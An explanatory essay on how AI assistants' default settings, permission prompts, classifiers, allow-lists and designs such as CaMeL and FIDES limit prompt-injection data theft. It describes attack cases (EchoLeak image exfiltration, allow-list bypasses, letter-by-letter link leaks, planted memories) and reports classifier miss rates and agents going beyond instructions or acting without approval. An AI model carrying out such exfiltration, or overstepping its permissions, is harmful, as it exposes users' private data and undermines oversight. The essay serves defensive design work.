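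Whether an assistant needs to read certain data depends largely on how the company describes the assistant's purpose. Searching a user's private correspondence is hard to call necessary for answering a question about leave policy, but nearly everything in the mailbox might be necessary for a personal assistant that is meant to know the user's affairs. Companies therefore have an incentive to describe the purpose broadly, and regulators have reason to ask for a narrower description.

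An opt-out default is not automatically unlawful under the GDPR. The EU's highest court ruled in 2019 that a pre-ticked box does not count as consent, but consent is only one of several legal grounds for processing data. Article 25 of the GDPR binds whoever decides why and how to process the data, which for a workplace assistant is usually the employer. A company that never opened its Copilot settings may therefore be legally responsible for a default that GitHub chose.

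Article 25 of the Digital Services Act, which is separate from Article 25 of the GDPR, comes closest to a ban on dark patterns. It forbids online platforms from designing interfaces that deceive or manipulate users or otherwise seriously impair their ability to make free and informed decisions. It mentions nearly the same practices that auditors look for: giving some choices more prominence, asking again after the user has chosen, and making a service harder to leave than to join.

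But this law defines an online platform as a service that stores its users' content and spreads it to the public, such as a social network or a marketplace. A private conversation with an assistant probably falls outside that definition. The ban also excludes practices that the GDPR or EU consumer law already covers, so it would not apply in many disputes about connecting a mailbox.

The Cyber Resilience Act is the only one of the three mainly about security. It requires manufacturers to sell software and devices with a secure configuration by default and to limit the ways an attacker can get in. Manufacturers have had to report actively exploited flaws since 11 September 2026, but the duty on secure defaults applies only from 11 December 2027. Products already on the market by then are exempt from that duty unless the manufacturer substantially modifies them, though assistants change so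 often that few may stay exempt for long.

The act covers desktop programs, phone apps and browser extensions, along with the online services they need to work. It probably doesn't cover an assistant that people use only through a website. The act doesn't specify whether a secure configuration can include reading email from strangers without being asked, so that will depend on the technical standards and each manufacturer's own risk assessment. After EchoLeak and its successors, a manufacturer would find it difficult to justify an assessment that left out prompt injection.

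The European Commission also plans a Digital Fairness Act to address dark patterns in consumer products more generally, with a proposal scheduled for the last quarter of 2026. The European Parliament and the member states then have to agree on a text, which usually takes more than a year, and companies normally get further time to comply. Because the plan concerns consumers, it could eventually affect how Google presents Gemini to someone with a personal Gmail account, but it would probably do little for an employee whose administrator never configured Copilot.

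## Is it safer to ask the user every time?

A maker could have the assistant ask the user each time instead of choosing a broad or narrow default. A permission prompt is a dialogue that asks the user to approve an access or an action before it happens. The user sees each request and can refuse a bad one. They also have information the product lacks, such as whether they are expecting an invoice from a particular supplier.

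Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested this on 113 people in the United States who did not work in software. They supervised an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions, such as booking a ride to the airport. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for. Participants who had to approve every action refused those seven 59.6 percent of the time and approved the actions the task required 94.1 percent of the time. Of these participants, 88 percent let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, but only 35 percent let it read private messages, and 21 percent let it announce publicly that they were travelling.

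So people can use prompts sensibly. But the test made this fairly easy. Each prompt described the action in plain language, the whole day took a couple of minutes, and more than a third of the requests went too far, a much higher share than in ordinary use.

### What approval rates show

In its Manual mode, Claude Code asks before it edits files or runs most commands. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, from March 2026, reports that users accepted 93 percent of these prompts. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that the figure was 97 percent by August, and that users rejected 39 percent of the plans Claude proposed. A plan describes what Claude intends to do. Claude presents it before changing anything, and the user can approve it or tell Claude what to do differently.

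The contrast suggests that people do consider a question when it concerns what they want. Someone reading a plan has to decide whether the assistant has understood a job that they know better than anyone. Someone reading a prompt for a single command may have to work out what a line of code will do. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, asked 203 developers why they interrupt their coding agents. Sixty-five percent said they did so because the agent had misunderstood the task or was heading in the wrong direction, and 34 percent because it was about to run a risky or destructive command. Many rejected plans were probably harmless, and the user just wanted the job done another way, so the 39 percent doesn't measure how well people spot attacks.

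The 97 percent doesn't prove that people are inattentive, either. Let h be the share of requests that are harmful, s the share of harmless requests that users approve, and b the share of harmful ones they approve. The approval rate is

A = (1 − h)s + hb

Suppose one request in 1,000 is harmful and users approve all the harmless ones. A user who catches every harmful request approves 99.9 percent of requests, and one who never looks approves 100 percent. The approval rate therefore hardly depends on the share of harmful requests the user catches, which is what matters for safety. Anthropic concedes that most prompts are probably for safe commands. The rise in the approval rate from 93 to 97 percent is also weak evidence of growing carelessness, since Claude may have proposed fewer bad commands, and many of the users who most disliked prompts may have stopped using Manual mode by August.

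#### Planting a dangerous request

Researchers can measure how often users catch harmful requests by planting one and seeing who approves it. Anthropic reports a test of this kind with 1,053 paid developers, who did not know what the study was looking for. Partway through each session, the company running the test replaced one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6 percent of the developers refused it. The share who refused fell from about 17 percent to 5 percent after 50 prompts.

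Anthropic had a stake in this result, because it was about to replace most of these prompts. Paid testers may also have been less careful than people working on their own projects. But even if those people were three times as careful, they would still approve more than half of such commands.

The rarity of bad requests probably explains much of the large gap between this result and Yan's 59.6 percent. Yan's participants saw an unrequested action every two or three prompts, while the developers saw one dangerous command among many routine ones.

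### Older evidence on warnings

Adrienne Porter Felt and colleagues (2012) found similar behaviour in *Android Permissions*, which examined the permission screens that Android phones then showed before installing an app. They surveyed 308 users online and observed 25 in a laboratory. In each study, 17 percent of participants paid attention to the permissions when installing an app. Only 3 percent of the survey respondents correctly answered all three questions about what particular permissions allowed. Those screens resembled the consent screens that users now see when they connect a mailbox to an assistant.

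Browser warnings were more effective. For *Alice in Warningland* (2013), Devdatta Akhawe and Felt recorded more than 25 million warnings in Chrome and Firefox. Users clicked through about a tenth of Firefox's malware and phishing warnings and about a quarter of Chrome's. They clicked through a third of Firefox's warnings about a site's encryption certificate, but 70 percent of Chrome's. People evidently heed some warnings, and a warning's design matters a great deal.

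People seem to pay less attention as they repeat a review task. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) followed 400 people through 11,429 reviews of code written by AI agents. As the reviewers gained experience, their approval rate rose by 14.5 percentage points and they wrote 22 percent fewer comments on specific lines. The changes they reviewed had not become smaller, and approval of human-written code fell in the same projects over the same period. The drop in comments suggests that reviewers were looking less closely, though some may also have learned that the agents were reliable.

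In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 61 percent of the developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code still often approved at least one type of action without a close look. The figure was 67 percent among the other developers, and the difference was not statistically significant. Developers who knew of a security or privacy incident involving agents were more likely to approve actions without a close look than those who didn't, perhaps because heavy users hear about more incidents and face more prompts. The survey relied on volunteers' descriptions of their own habits.

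Too many prompts can also lead people to turn them off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files. In 80 of them, the user had allowed actions to run without asking. In 31, the user had approved a prompt that showed a command but not what it would do to the files.

#### Can fewer questions be safer?

*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) uses a model of human fatigue to argue that asking users more often can make a product less safe. For a rough illustration based on Anthropic's figures, suppose users catch 17 percent of harmful requests when they answer few prompts and 5 percent when they answer many. If a product asks about everything, users catch 5 percent. If it asks only about the riskiest actions, they catch more as long as those actions include more than about 30 percent of the harmful ones, since 30 percent of 17 percent is about 5 percent.

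Asking users fewer questions doesn't automatically lead to better answers, though. Yan tested two other designs, which reduced the prompts from 18 to about 10 or 11. In one, a model screened the actions and passed the doubtful ones to the user. In the other, participants first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for four types of action, such as spending money or reading private information.

| Design | Prompts per person | Unrequested actions blocked |
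|---|---|---|
| Ask about every action | 18.0 | 59.6% |
| A model screens actions first | 10.0 | 53.9% |
| The user sets standing rules | 10.9 | 39.6% |

The standing rules did worst, mainly because participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules and then approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions they were asked about. Yan added participants to this group later without random assignment, which weakens the comparison, and eighteen prompts are probably too few to tire anyone. Still, the results are evidence against assuming that people will give the attention they save to the remaining questions.

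### Letting a model answer the prompts

Makers have mainly responded by having a model answer most of the questions. In Claude Code's auto mode, a classifier checks potentially damaging actions before they run. Anthropic introduced the mode as an optional preview in *Auto mode for Claude Code*. On 14 August 2026, it became the default for new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans, except where a user or administrator had already set another default. Enterprise customers still started in Manual mode in September, according to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*. In October, Anthropic extended auto mode to most Claude apps. In Claude Science, where it is on by default, it lets the assistant call connectors without asking about every step.

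Auto mode checks both what Claude reads and what it does. When Claude fetches a file or a web page, a probe scans the text and adds a warning if the text looks like a prompt injection. When Claude then proposes an action, a classifier compares it with what the user asked for. The classifier isn't given the fetched text, which makes it harder for that text to influence its decision. If the classifier blocks an action, Claude looks for a safer way to do the task. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code prompts the user.

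In Anthropic's tests from March, the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4 percent of 10,000 ordinary actions. It missed 5.7 percent of 1,000 artificial attempts to send data out, and 17 percent of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond its instructions. With so few real cases, the true miss rate for such cases could plausibly be between 9 and 30 percent. In the August study, auto mode would have blocked 89 percent of the dangerous commands, letting through about an eighth as many as the developers did.

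That is strong evidence against relying on tired people, but it doesn't show that the classifier beats a careful person. Anthropic wrote in March that auto mode was "not a drop-in replacement for careful human review" of high-stakes systems. The commissioned injection test, in which all 720 attempts failed, adds little evidence about the classifier, because attacks on Anthropic's latest models succeeded only 0.09 percent of the time on average even with the classifier's checks switched off.

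GitHub's version leaves more decisions to the user. Its assisted permissions, which GitHub (2026) made generally available on 26 October, use a language model to approve clearly safe requests and ask the user about the rest. Users have to select this mode, although an administrator can make it the starting mode or disable it. Manual approval remains the default in the code editor VS Code, according to Microsoft's *Manage approvals and permissions*. GitHub's announcement includes no test results. Microsoft's *Secure development with AI in VS Code* warns that the model can make mistakes and that fewer prompts are not evidence of safety.

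#### The critics' reply

Willison (2026), in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, accepts that a classifier is better than constantly asking people to approve actions. But he points to the 11 percent of dangerous commands that auto mode would have missed, and he wants independent confirmation of Anthropic's results. He would rather run agents without access to data or tools that could cause harm. His argument is a good reason not to replace isolation with a classifier, because isolation limits the damage even when the classifier is wrong.

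Another criticism is that people can't tell who is making the decision. In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) reviewed 21 proposed permission systems and tried five commercial assistants. The commercial products mostly offered a choice between frequent prompts and automatic review that users could hardly see or control. When they set a tool to "Needs approval" in Claude's chat app, Claude still created an email draft without asking. They tested the products in May and June 2026, so this may have changed. But a user who believes the assistant will ask has less reason to check what it did.

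### Most prompts come after the reading

These prompts and classifiers mostly apply to actions rather than reading. In Claude Code's Manual mode, the assistant can read files without asking. GitHub's *Allowing and denying tool use* describes a similar rule for Copilot's command-line program, which reads and searches files automatically but asks before it edits them or opens a web address. ChatGPT's standard permission level is probably similar.

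An assistant may already have read a stranger's instructions by the time it asks the user to approve an action. The user can still stop it from deleting a file or sending an email, but some harms can occur without any approval, such as a skewed recommendation or the data theft in EchoLeak.

An older mode of VS Code asks the user twice before its assistant reads a web page. The user first approves contacting the address, which guards against sending data to an untrusted site. After the page arrives, the user approves adding its text to the context. Even a site on the trusted list needs this second approval unless the user has waived it. This is sensible because a trusted site can contain text by strangers, as GitHub's issue trackers do. Microsoft plans to remove this mode in February 2027. In the newer mode, users can approve fetching from a site once, for the session, or always.

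A user who is asked to approve reading an email can't know whether it contains an injection without reading it first, including any hidden text, and someone who has read all their email no longer needs a summary. Users can judge whether a source is relevant. Most people could answer "Should I search your mailbox to answer a question about leave?" But they would have to pay attention to the question, and in the survey by Wu and colleagues, 36 percent of developers often approved requests for access to the internet and connected tools without close review, the highest share for any type of request.

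A product could also try to predict the user's answer. *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (2025) surveyed 205 users about when an assistant should access or share their data, and used the results to design a preliminary model that predicts their choices. Salerno, Gao and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026). They warn that repeated approval may reflect fatigue rather than a stable preference. A model trained on a tired user's answers could learn to approve everything.

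### How many questions would that be?

Suppose Marek has six conversations with his assistant in one working day, and it wants to read 200 items in total.

| Conversation | What the assistant wants to read | Items | Sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morning inbox summary | 60 emails | 60 | 1 |
| Plans for Thursday | 5 calendar entries, 10 emails, 5 files | 20 | 3 |
| Preparing for a customer meeting | 25 emails, 20 files, 5 web pages | 50 | 3 |
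| Leave policy | 5 files, 5 emails | 10 | 2 |
| Choosing a removal company | 10 emails, 15 web pages | 25 | 2 |
| Afternoon inbox summary | 35 emails | 35 | 1 |

The participants in Yan's study who approved every action took about eight seconds per prompt. At that speed, the three ways of asking would take up very different amounts of Marek's time.

| The assistant asks about | Questions a day | Time |
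|---|---|---|
| Each item | 200 | 27 minutes |
| Each source, once per conversation | 12 | 1.6 minutes |
| Each session (one conversation) | 6 | 48 seconds |

Asking the user about each item does not work. Marek would reach his fiftieth question before the assistant finished the morning summary, and by the fiftieth question only 5 percent of Anthropic's testers were catching a dangerous command.

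Asking about each source is much more practical, though it has the same limit as consulting a source only when the user names it. Marek can refuse access to his mailbox when he asks about leave, but not when he wants an inbox summary.

One question per session is quicker still, but if it covers all the sources together, Marek will probably say yes to get the leave policy, which also gives the assistant the five emails. A session-wide question works better when it describes the job. Claude's Chrome extension has offered this since November 2025, according to Anthropic's *Release notes* (2026). The user approves a plan, and Claude completes the workflow within the plan's limits without asking again. People seem to think about this kind of question. But the user may approve the plan before Claude has read the pages it will visit, so the approval protects the user only if the product then keeps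 Claude to the plan.

Marek's assistant might also take three actions that affect other people, such as replying to a customer, moving a meeting and sharing a file. Asking about each action as well as each source would bring the total to 15 questions, slightly fewer than Yan's participants answered in their simulated day.

Many products also let users save an answer. If Marek chose "always allow" for all four sources, he would answer each question only once, and his answers would then work like a broad default.

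## Which default designs reduce the risk, and what do they cost?

Even if Marek answers fifteen approval questions a day, he can't tell which email carries an injection. The assistant's maker can choose defaults that still protect him when he approves the wrong thing. Some of these defaults make the assistant read less, and others let it read widely but limit what a successful injection can do.

To compare these designs, it helps to ask which of Willison's three conditions for data theft (private data, untrusted content and an outbound channel) each one removes, which known attack it would have stopped, what the user loses, and how good the evidence is.

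### Reading less

| Default | Condition it removes | Known case it would have stopped | What the user loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sources stay off until the user connects them | Private data and untrusted content from those sources | EchoLeak, for employees who had never turned on mailbox search | Answers that depend on a source, until they connect it |
| Outside mail and unsolicited shared files stay out unless the user names them | Most untrusted content | EchoLeak and GeminiJack, as demonstrated | Customers' and suppliers' messages in general searches |
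| Suggested prompts cover only the item on screen | None, though the assistant reads less untrusted content | Superhuman, if the user took the suggestion with a harmless email open | Warnings about things they didn't know to ask about |
| Prefilled prompts wait for the user to send them | None, but the user can stop the request | Reprompt and SearchLeak, if the victim closed the tab | One keypress |

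Research on defaults in other fields supports leaving sources off, because it suggests that many people would never connect a source that started off. Some sources already start off. When ChatGPT gained access to iCloud Mail and Calendar in October 2026, OpenAI left users to connect them. But this default no longer protects users once they connect a source, and everyone exposed to ShadowLeak had connected Gmail.

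A maker can also separate browsing from the user's accounts. ChatGPT Atlas, OpenAI's browser, has a logged-out mode in which the agent starts a task without being signed in to any site. OpenAI recommends it for tasks such as holiday research. If logged-out mode were the default, most browsing would involve much less private data, and users would sign in only for tasks that need an account.

To exclude outsiders, a product must identify who wrote each item. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, point out that mail servers can authenticate a sender's address. This helps detect forged addresses but not messages sent from hijacked accounts. How much needed mail the filter hides depends on the mailbox. In Marek's, it would hide six messages from customers and suppliers. No maker appears to have published how often such a filter hides something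 the user needed.

The case for narrower suggestions is based mostly on reasoning, and ChatGPhish showed that even the item on screen can contain an injection. Holding prefilled prompts until the user sends them has so little downside that weak evidence is enough to justify it.

### Reading widely but sending less

Willison (2026, *OpenAI Help*) argues in a comment on Lockdown Mode that the outbound channel is by far the easiest of the three conditions to restrict without making an assistant much less useful. This is plausible for office work, because summarizing an inbox requires private data and usually some strangers' text, but rarely contact with an outside server.

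#### No web access after reading a document

The chat assistant in DEVONthink, a program for storing and searching documents, stops downloading web pages once it has accessed a document's content, annotations or comments, even if the user allows downloads (Neumann, 2026, *How to Protect Against Prompt Injections*). This blocks one way of leaking data, in which an injection in the document makes the assistant request a page whose address contains stolen text.

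The same default would probably have stopped Reprompt, in which Copilot sent out personal information this way. But it would have worked only if Copilot treated the username and earlier conversations as private data, because the demonstration used no documents.

The user can no longer check a document against the web in the same conversation. Images need their own rule because EchoLeak's data left through an image, not a page download. DEVONthink has a separate setting for remote images, and Neumann suggests that people who enable web search consider turning that setting off. The evidence here is the maker's description of its product, not a test.

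#### Lists of approved domains

By default, Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office tasks, allows outbound traffic only to domains on a list. This blocks the simplest thefts, which send data to the attacker's own server. In January 2026, however, the security company PromptArmor found a way to get files out through a service on the list.

Other lists have failed in similar ways. Willison describes one at Salesforce that still included an expired domain, which researchers then registered. The default list in Antigravity, Google's programming tool, included a site where anyone can record incoming requests. EchoLeak and the Superhuman attack also used approved addresses. These cases show that a safe list is hard to write, but not how often lists work, since researchers seldom publish attacks that a list stopped.

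A list also protects only the traffic checked against it. Cloud Security Alliance's *Top 6 Claude Cowork Security Risks to Watch* warns that Cowork's web search and page fetching bypass these controls. Since 29 May 2026, administrators have been able to restrict which sites Cowork fetches when it processes search results, according to PromptArmor's *Implement Claude Cowork Securely*.

Claude's chat app has a different limit. Claude may open a web address that the user typed or a web search returned, but not one it composed itself. An injection therefore can't simply tell Claude to add private information to an address and open it.

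Until July 2026, Claude could also follow links on pages it had already opened. Ayush Paul built a site whose links let Claude spell out a user's name, home city and employer letter by letter. Anthropic fixed this by no longer letting Claude follow such links, which also made it harder for Claude to browse from page to page.

#### Limits on sending email

A connector can withhold the tools an attacker would need. Considus' *Prompt injection, where each Proton Bridge MCP defence stops* (2026) describes a connector for Proton Mail with three modes. In the first, the assistant can only read. In the second, it can also file, label and draft messages, but it has none of the five tools that send them. In the third, it has all the tools.

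Even in the full mode, the connector blocks mail to any address that has appeared only in the text of a message or an attachment. An injected instruction to forward invoices to such an address will fail even if the model follows it. The rule seems to leave one gap, though, because a stranger who emails the user appears in the "From" line and so becomes an allowed recipient.

In the second mode, the user has to send each draft, which is little extra work for most people. Considus' developer says he works with drafts most days. This is again a maker's account, although an unusually frank one. He describes the connector's confirmation step as "a speed bump and not a wall", because a manipulated assistant could confirm the message itself.

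#### No memories from fetched text

If an assistant saves nothing from fetched text to memory, an injection in that text cannot plant a false memory that affects later conversations, though all three conditions for theft can still hold. This default would have stopped the memory entry that Varonis planted through a web page in CoSnitch. It would stop "Summarize with AI" buttons from planting memories only if the product also treated a prefilled prompt as a stranger's text.

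The user loses little, since someone who wants the assistant to remember a date from an email would just have to type it or confirm the note. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) recommends that companies isolate and review what agents remember, but there appears to be no published test of how much this helps.

#### Lockdown Mode

OpenAI's Lockdown Mode combines several limits on outbound traffic. OpenAI announced it for enterprise plans in February 2026 and extended it to personal accounts in June (*Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT*). When it is on, ChatGPT browses only stored copies of web pages, so no live request leaves OpenAI's network. ChatGPT may not show images in ordinary answers and can't download files for analysis. Agent mode is off, and so is Deep Research, which ShadowLeak depended on.

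In Lockdown Mode, ChatGPT on personal accounts can still use connected data it has already synced, but it can't check the live service or change anything there, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's new Lockdown Mode lets you disable web access and more*. Marek could ask about mail ChatGPT synced last week, but perhaps not about a message that arrived a minute ago, and ChatGPT couldn't move a meeting for him.

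These rules are fixed, so an attacker can't turn them off by manipulating the model. But OpenAI acknowledges that injections can still reach the context through a stored page or an uploaded file and make an answer wrong. OpenAI also doesn't guarantee that the mode will stop all data from leaving, and the mode doesn't affect network access in Codex, its programming assistant. There appear to be no public figures on how many attacks the mode stops.

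OpenAI says most users don't need Lockdown Mode. The complete mode would be a poor default because it removes some of ChatGPT's most capable features, but some of its restrictions take away far less than others. Blocking images from outside addresses would close a route that EchoLeak, SearchLeak and the Superhuman attack all used, and few summaries need such images.

#### The Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns Willison's conditions into a rule for developers. In any one session, an agent should have at most two of these properties:

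- **A:** It can process untrustworthy inputs.
- **B:** It has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- **C:** It can change things or communicate with the outside.

Property C covers actions such as deleting a file, as well as outbound channels. If a task requires all three properties, Meta says the agent should not act without a person's approval or some other reliable check.

Meta gives the example of an email assistant that receives a spam message telling it to forward the contents of the inbox. The assistant could have access to private data and send mail freely, but read messages only from trusted senders. It could read messages from anyone and send mail freely, but work in a test environment without private data. Or it could read the whole inbox, but send mail only to trusted recipients or after a person has checked the draft. Any of these designs would stop the theft, but only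 the last still lets the assistant summarise the whole inbox.

An agent can also change its properties during a session. It might browse the web first, then permanently switch off outside communication before opening internal systems. DEVONthink's default works much the same way.

The rule is easy to apply, and it makes developers decide what to give up. Meta supports it with hypothetical examples, not trials. Its main weakness is that it relies on human approval. Meta accepts that users may confirm a warning blindly, and most developers in Anthropic's test approved a dangerous command. An assistant that has A and B and sends mail once a user approves may therefore be close to having all three in practice.

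### Separating the plan from the data

CaMeL, which Google DeepMind researchers introduced in 2025, lets an assistant use strangers' text without letting that text choose its actions. It builds on Willison's design, which uses two language models. The planning model receives the user's request but no fetched text, while the quarantined model reads the fetched text but has no tools.

Suppose Marek asks for the price in the removal company's latest email to be sent to Ana.

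1. The planning model receives his request and a description of the available tools. It writes a short program that finds the email, extracts the price and sends it to Ana.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. It fetches the email and stores the text where the planning model can't see it.
3. The quarantined model reads the email and returns the price.
4. The interpreter labels the price with its source and with the people who may see it.
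5. Before the interpreter sends anything, it checks the labels against security rules. If they allow the message, Ana receives the price.

If the email also contains an instruction to send Marek's bank details to a stranger, it may mislead the quarantined model. But that model can only return a value, and the program has no step that sends bank details anywhere, so the attacker can at most make the price wrong.

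The labels matter when the fetched text supplies something more sensitive than a price. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a program that looks up Bob's email address in a chat channel and then emails him. An injection in the channel could replace the address, so a rule has to stop the program from using a recipient that came from untrusted text.

CaMeL would probably have stopped Invariant Labs' attack on GitHub projects, because a plan to look at public issues has no step for opening private projects. The separation alone might not have stopped EchoLeak, because the security rules would also have to cover images.

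#### What the separation costs

Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, tested CaMeL on 112 professional tasks in which one agent delegates work to four specialised agents. When every agent used CaMeL, the share of completed tasks fell by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models. For the two strongest, Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, the average fall was 13.4 points.

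Much of the difficulty arises because the planning model writes its program before it sees any data. It can't easily handle a request such as "Do the tasks on my list for today", because the next step depends on what's on the list.

FIDES, the Microsoft system that Costa and colleagues built, plans one step at a time and hides only the untrusted parts of what it fetches. It can also let the planner see very short answers. Suppose a user asks the assistant to create a calendar entry if an email requests a meeting. The quarantined model can answer only yes or no, which is too short to contain an instruction. A second query then copies the details into the calendar form.

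Costa and colleagues tested FIDES with GPT-4o, without the restriction to such short answers. They compared it with an ordinary agent, with and without security checks that block risky actions once the planner has seen untrusted text.

| Tasks completed when nobody attacked | Ordinary agent, no checks | Ordinary agent with checks | FIDES with checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
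| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

The researchers counted 152 successful attacks on the unprotected agent and none on either agent with checks. In many of the failed banking tasks, the user had asked the agent to read a file and follow its instructions. The checks blocked this by design, because a stranger could have written the file. They would also block a user who wanted the agent to pay a genuine bill this way.

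FIDES did worse than the ordinary agent on the travel tasks, partly because GPT-4o handled the hidden data badly. With o1, a stronger model, FIDES completed 68 percent of those tasks.

Stronger models also resist more attacks unaided, so CaMeL benefits them less. Peters-Gill and colleagues ran 949 attack tests on each model. Without CaMeL, attacks succeeded in 36.1 percent of tests on the older GPT-4.1, 1.5 percent on Fable 5 and none on GPT-5.5. A company that uses the best models would give up many completed tasks for little extra safety against a fixed set of attacks like this one. CaMeL is more valuable against a skilled attacker who keeps revising the attack, because it doesn't rely on the model to recognise attacks.

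#### CaMeL's successors

With CaMeL on each agent, attacks still succeeded in 0.2 percent of tests on average. Each time, one agent had passed a stranger's text to another as part of its instructions. Peters-Gill and colleagues' extension, multi-CaMeL, sends instructions and data between agents separately. No attack succeeded against it, and it completed only 3.2 percentage points fewer of the professional tasks than ordinary CaMeL.

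Nikolaou and colleagues' CaMeLoT checks the complete plan before any tool runs. If a plan would break a rule at its last step, the user learns this immediately, and the planning model receives an example of what would go wrong so it can write a better plan. The method sometimes rejects safe plans because it has to simplify loops.

Agents that operate a computer through screenshots are harder to protect, since the planner must plan for screens it will never see. Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, adapted CaMeL to these agents. Of 109 tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had completed without protection, the protected version completed 28 percent on its first attempt and 57 percent within five. Attackers could still mislead it about what was on the screen. For example, a fake cookie notice in an advertisement could lead it to a malicious site through a click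 already in its plan.

*The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) argues that neither CaMeL nor FIDES gives a sound guarantee for the arbitrary programs that agents write. They are still the best-tested designs here, and the only ones whose drawbacks have been measured.

### One assistant, two configurations

Suppose Marek's company gives him an assistant with access to his mailbox, a shared drive and web search. In the convenient configuration, it uses whichever of these seem relevant, loads images from any address and sends email without asking. The safe configuration has these defaults:

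- The assistant searches colleagues' mail and files automatically, but reads outside mail only when Marek asks for it.
- Web search turns off for the rest of a conversation once the assistant has read mail or files.
- The assistant loads no outside images, and it writes drafts that Marek sends himself.
- It saves to memory only what Marek types.

On Monday he makes three requests, each in a new conversation. He asks for a summary of his unread email, then for the company's leave policy. Finally, he asks the assistant to compare the removal companies' quotes with their online reviews and email its choice to Ana.

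| Request | Configuration | What the assistant reads | What it can send by itself | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inbox summary | Convenient | 60 emails, 26 of them from outside | Email, web requests, image requests | Complete summary |
| Inbox summary | Safe | 34 emails from colleagues | Nothing | Summary without the outside mail |
| Leave policy | Convenient | 5 files and 5 emails, one of them from a stranger | Email, web requests, image requests | Answered |
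| Leave policy | Safe | 5 files and 4 emails | Nothing | Answered |
| Removal company | Convenient | 10 emails, 4 of them from outside, and 15 web pages | Email, web requests, image requests | Done in one step |
| Removal company | Safe | The same 10 emails | Nothing | Fails: no reviews, and only a draft to Ana |

The safe configuration handles the leave question just as well. The inbox summary is incomplete, but the email program can list the 26 missing messages underneath without showing them to the assistant. Marek would then notice a customer's complaint and could ask the assistant to include it.

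The third request fails because it needs all three conditions at once. Marek can get the reviews in a new conversation where the assistant reads no mail or files, compare them with the quotes himself and send the draft. This might take him a few extra minutes.

In the convenient configuration, the assistant reads 46 items from outside the company across the three requests, always with access to private data and a way to send it out. In the safe configuration, it reads only the four quotes Marek asked about and can't send anything. An injection in one of those quotes could still make it recommend the wrong company, and Marek might pass that advice on to Ana.

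### Do strict defaults backfire?

If requests like the third fail every day, Marek may turn off all the limits or paste the company's mail into an assistant his employer hasn't approved. Either could leave him less safe than a broad default would, and the administrators might not know.

There is little evidence that strict defaults lead people to switch everything on or to use an unapproved tool, and no study seems to have measured how often this happens. On the forum of Cursor, a programming tool, a customer complained that new network limits had stopped agents from reaching a remote server, but one complaint can't show how common such frustration is. Some people whose agents damaged files had let actions run without approval, but there is no way to tell how many did so because they were tired of restrictions.

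Research on defaults, such as those in pension plans, suggests that most people would leave the settings alone. But unlike a pension default, a setting that blocks requests interrupts people's work, and each blocked request gives them a new reason to change it.

A rough calculation shows how strong the reaction would have to be. In the earlier illustration, the yearly risk of a successful attack was about 7 percent with broad reading and 0.18 percent with narrow reading. If a share f of people leave the narrow default for something with a yearly risk of u, the average risk is

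f × u + (1 − f) × 0.18%

If one person in five leaves, the average risk exceeds 7 percent only when u, the yearly risk for those who leave, is above about 34 percent. People who return to broad reading would face a risk of 7 percent, so the narrow default would still help overall. But people who switch to an unapproved tool could face a much higher risk. If attacks on that tool succeeded 10 percent of the time instead of 1 percent, the yearly risk at 200 items a day would be about 52 percent, and the narrow default would do more harm than good.

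The objection is therefore strongest where people can easily switch to a much less secure product. A maker can weaken the objection by offering a small exception when a request fails. For example, users can turn Lockdown Mode off for a single chat to finish a task, without changing the setting for their account.

### Consumers, companies and developers

Consumers have no administrator to correct a bad default, and a filter on outside mail would hide most of their mail from the assistant. For them, it makes more sense to keep each source off until the user connects it, and then to limit how data can leave. The product would block outside images and any web addresses that the assistant has composed from private data, and the assistant would draft mail instead of sending it.

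Companies can filter outside mail more easily, and they can pay someone to maintain a list of approved domains. Defaults still matter for them because administrators overlook settings, as GitHub's treatment of unconfigured policies showed. According to Anthropic's *Use Claude Cowork on Team and Enterprise plans*, Claude Cowork is on by default for organisations but off for those that have enabled the HIPAA setting, named after the American health privacy law. Anthropic is evidently willing to use a narrower default where data is especially sensitive.

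Administrators can also misjudge what a protective setting covers. In company-managed workspaces, Lockdown Mode doesn't automatically disable every app, so administrators have to decide which ones to allow. OpenAI advises them not to enable untrusted apps for people in Lockdown Mode, and not to let trusted apps make changes that an attacker might be able to see. In Cursor, an administrator's list of allowed domains replaces the default list instead of adding to it, so a short list can accidentally block sites that developers need.

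Developers often need an agent that can run code and reach the internet, so a complete block would make many tools useless to them. OpenAI lets them give Codex access to listed domains and puts an "Elevated Risk" label on the setting. The label is accurate, but the domain list probably protects more people, because nudges that only supply information had no clear effect in the research on defaults.

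A developer's choice can also become the default for everyone who uses the finished product. Brave's *Indirect Prompt Injection remains a fundamental security challenge for AI* describes a test of Tabstack, a Mozilla service that lets developers' agents use the web. Developers could add an instruction to restrict what the agent does, but Tabstack set none by default. When the researchers asked for a summary of a page, hidden text on the page made the agent send the conversation to a form the researchers controlled. Mozilla confirmed a fix on 1 June 2026, less than three weeks after the report.
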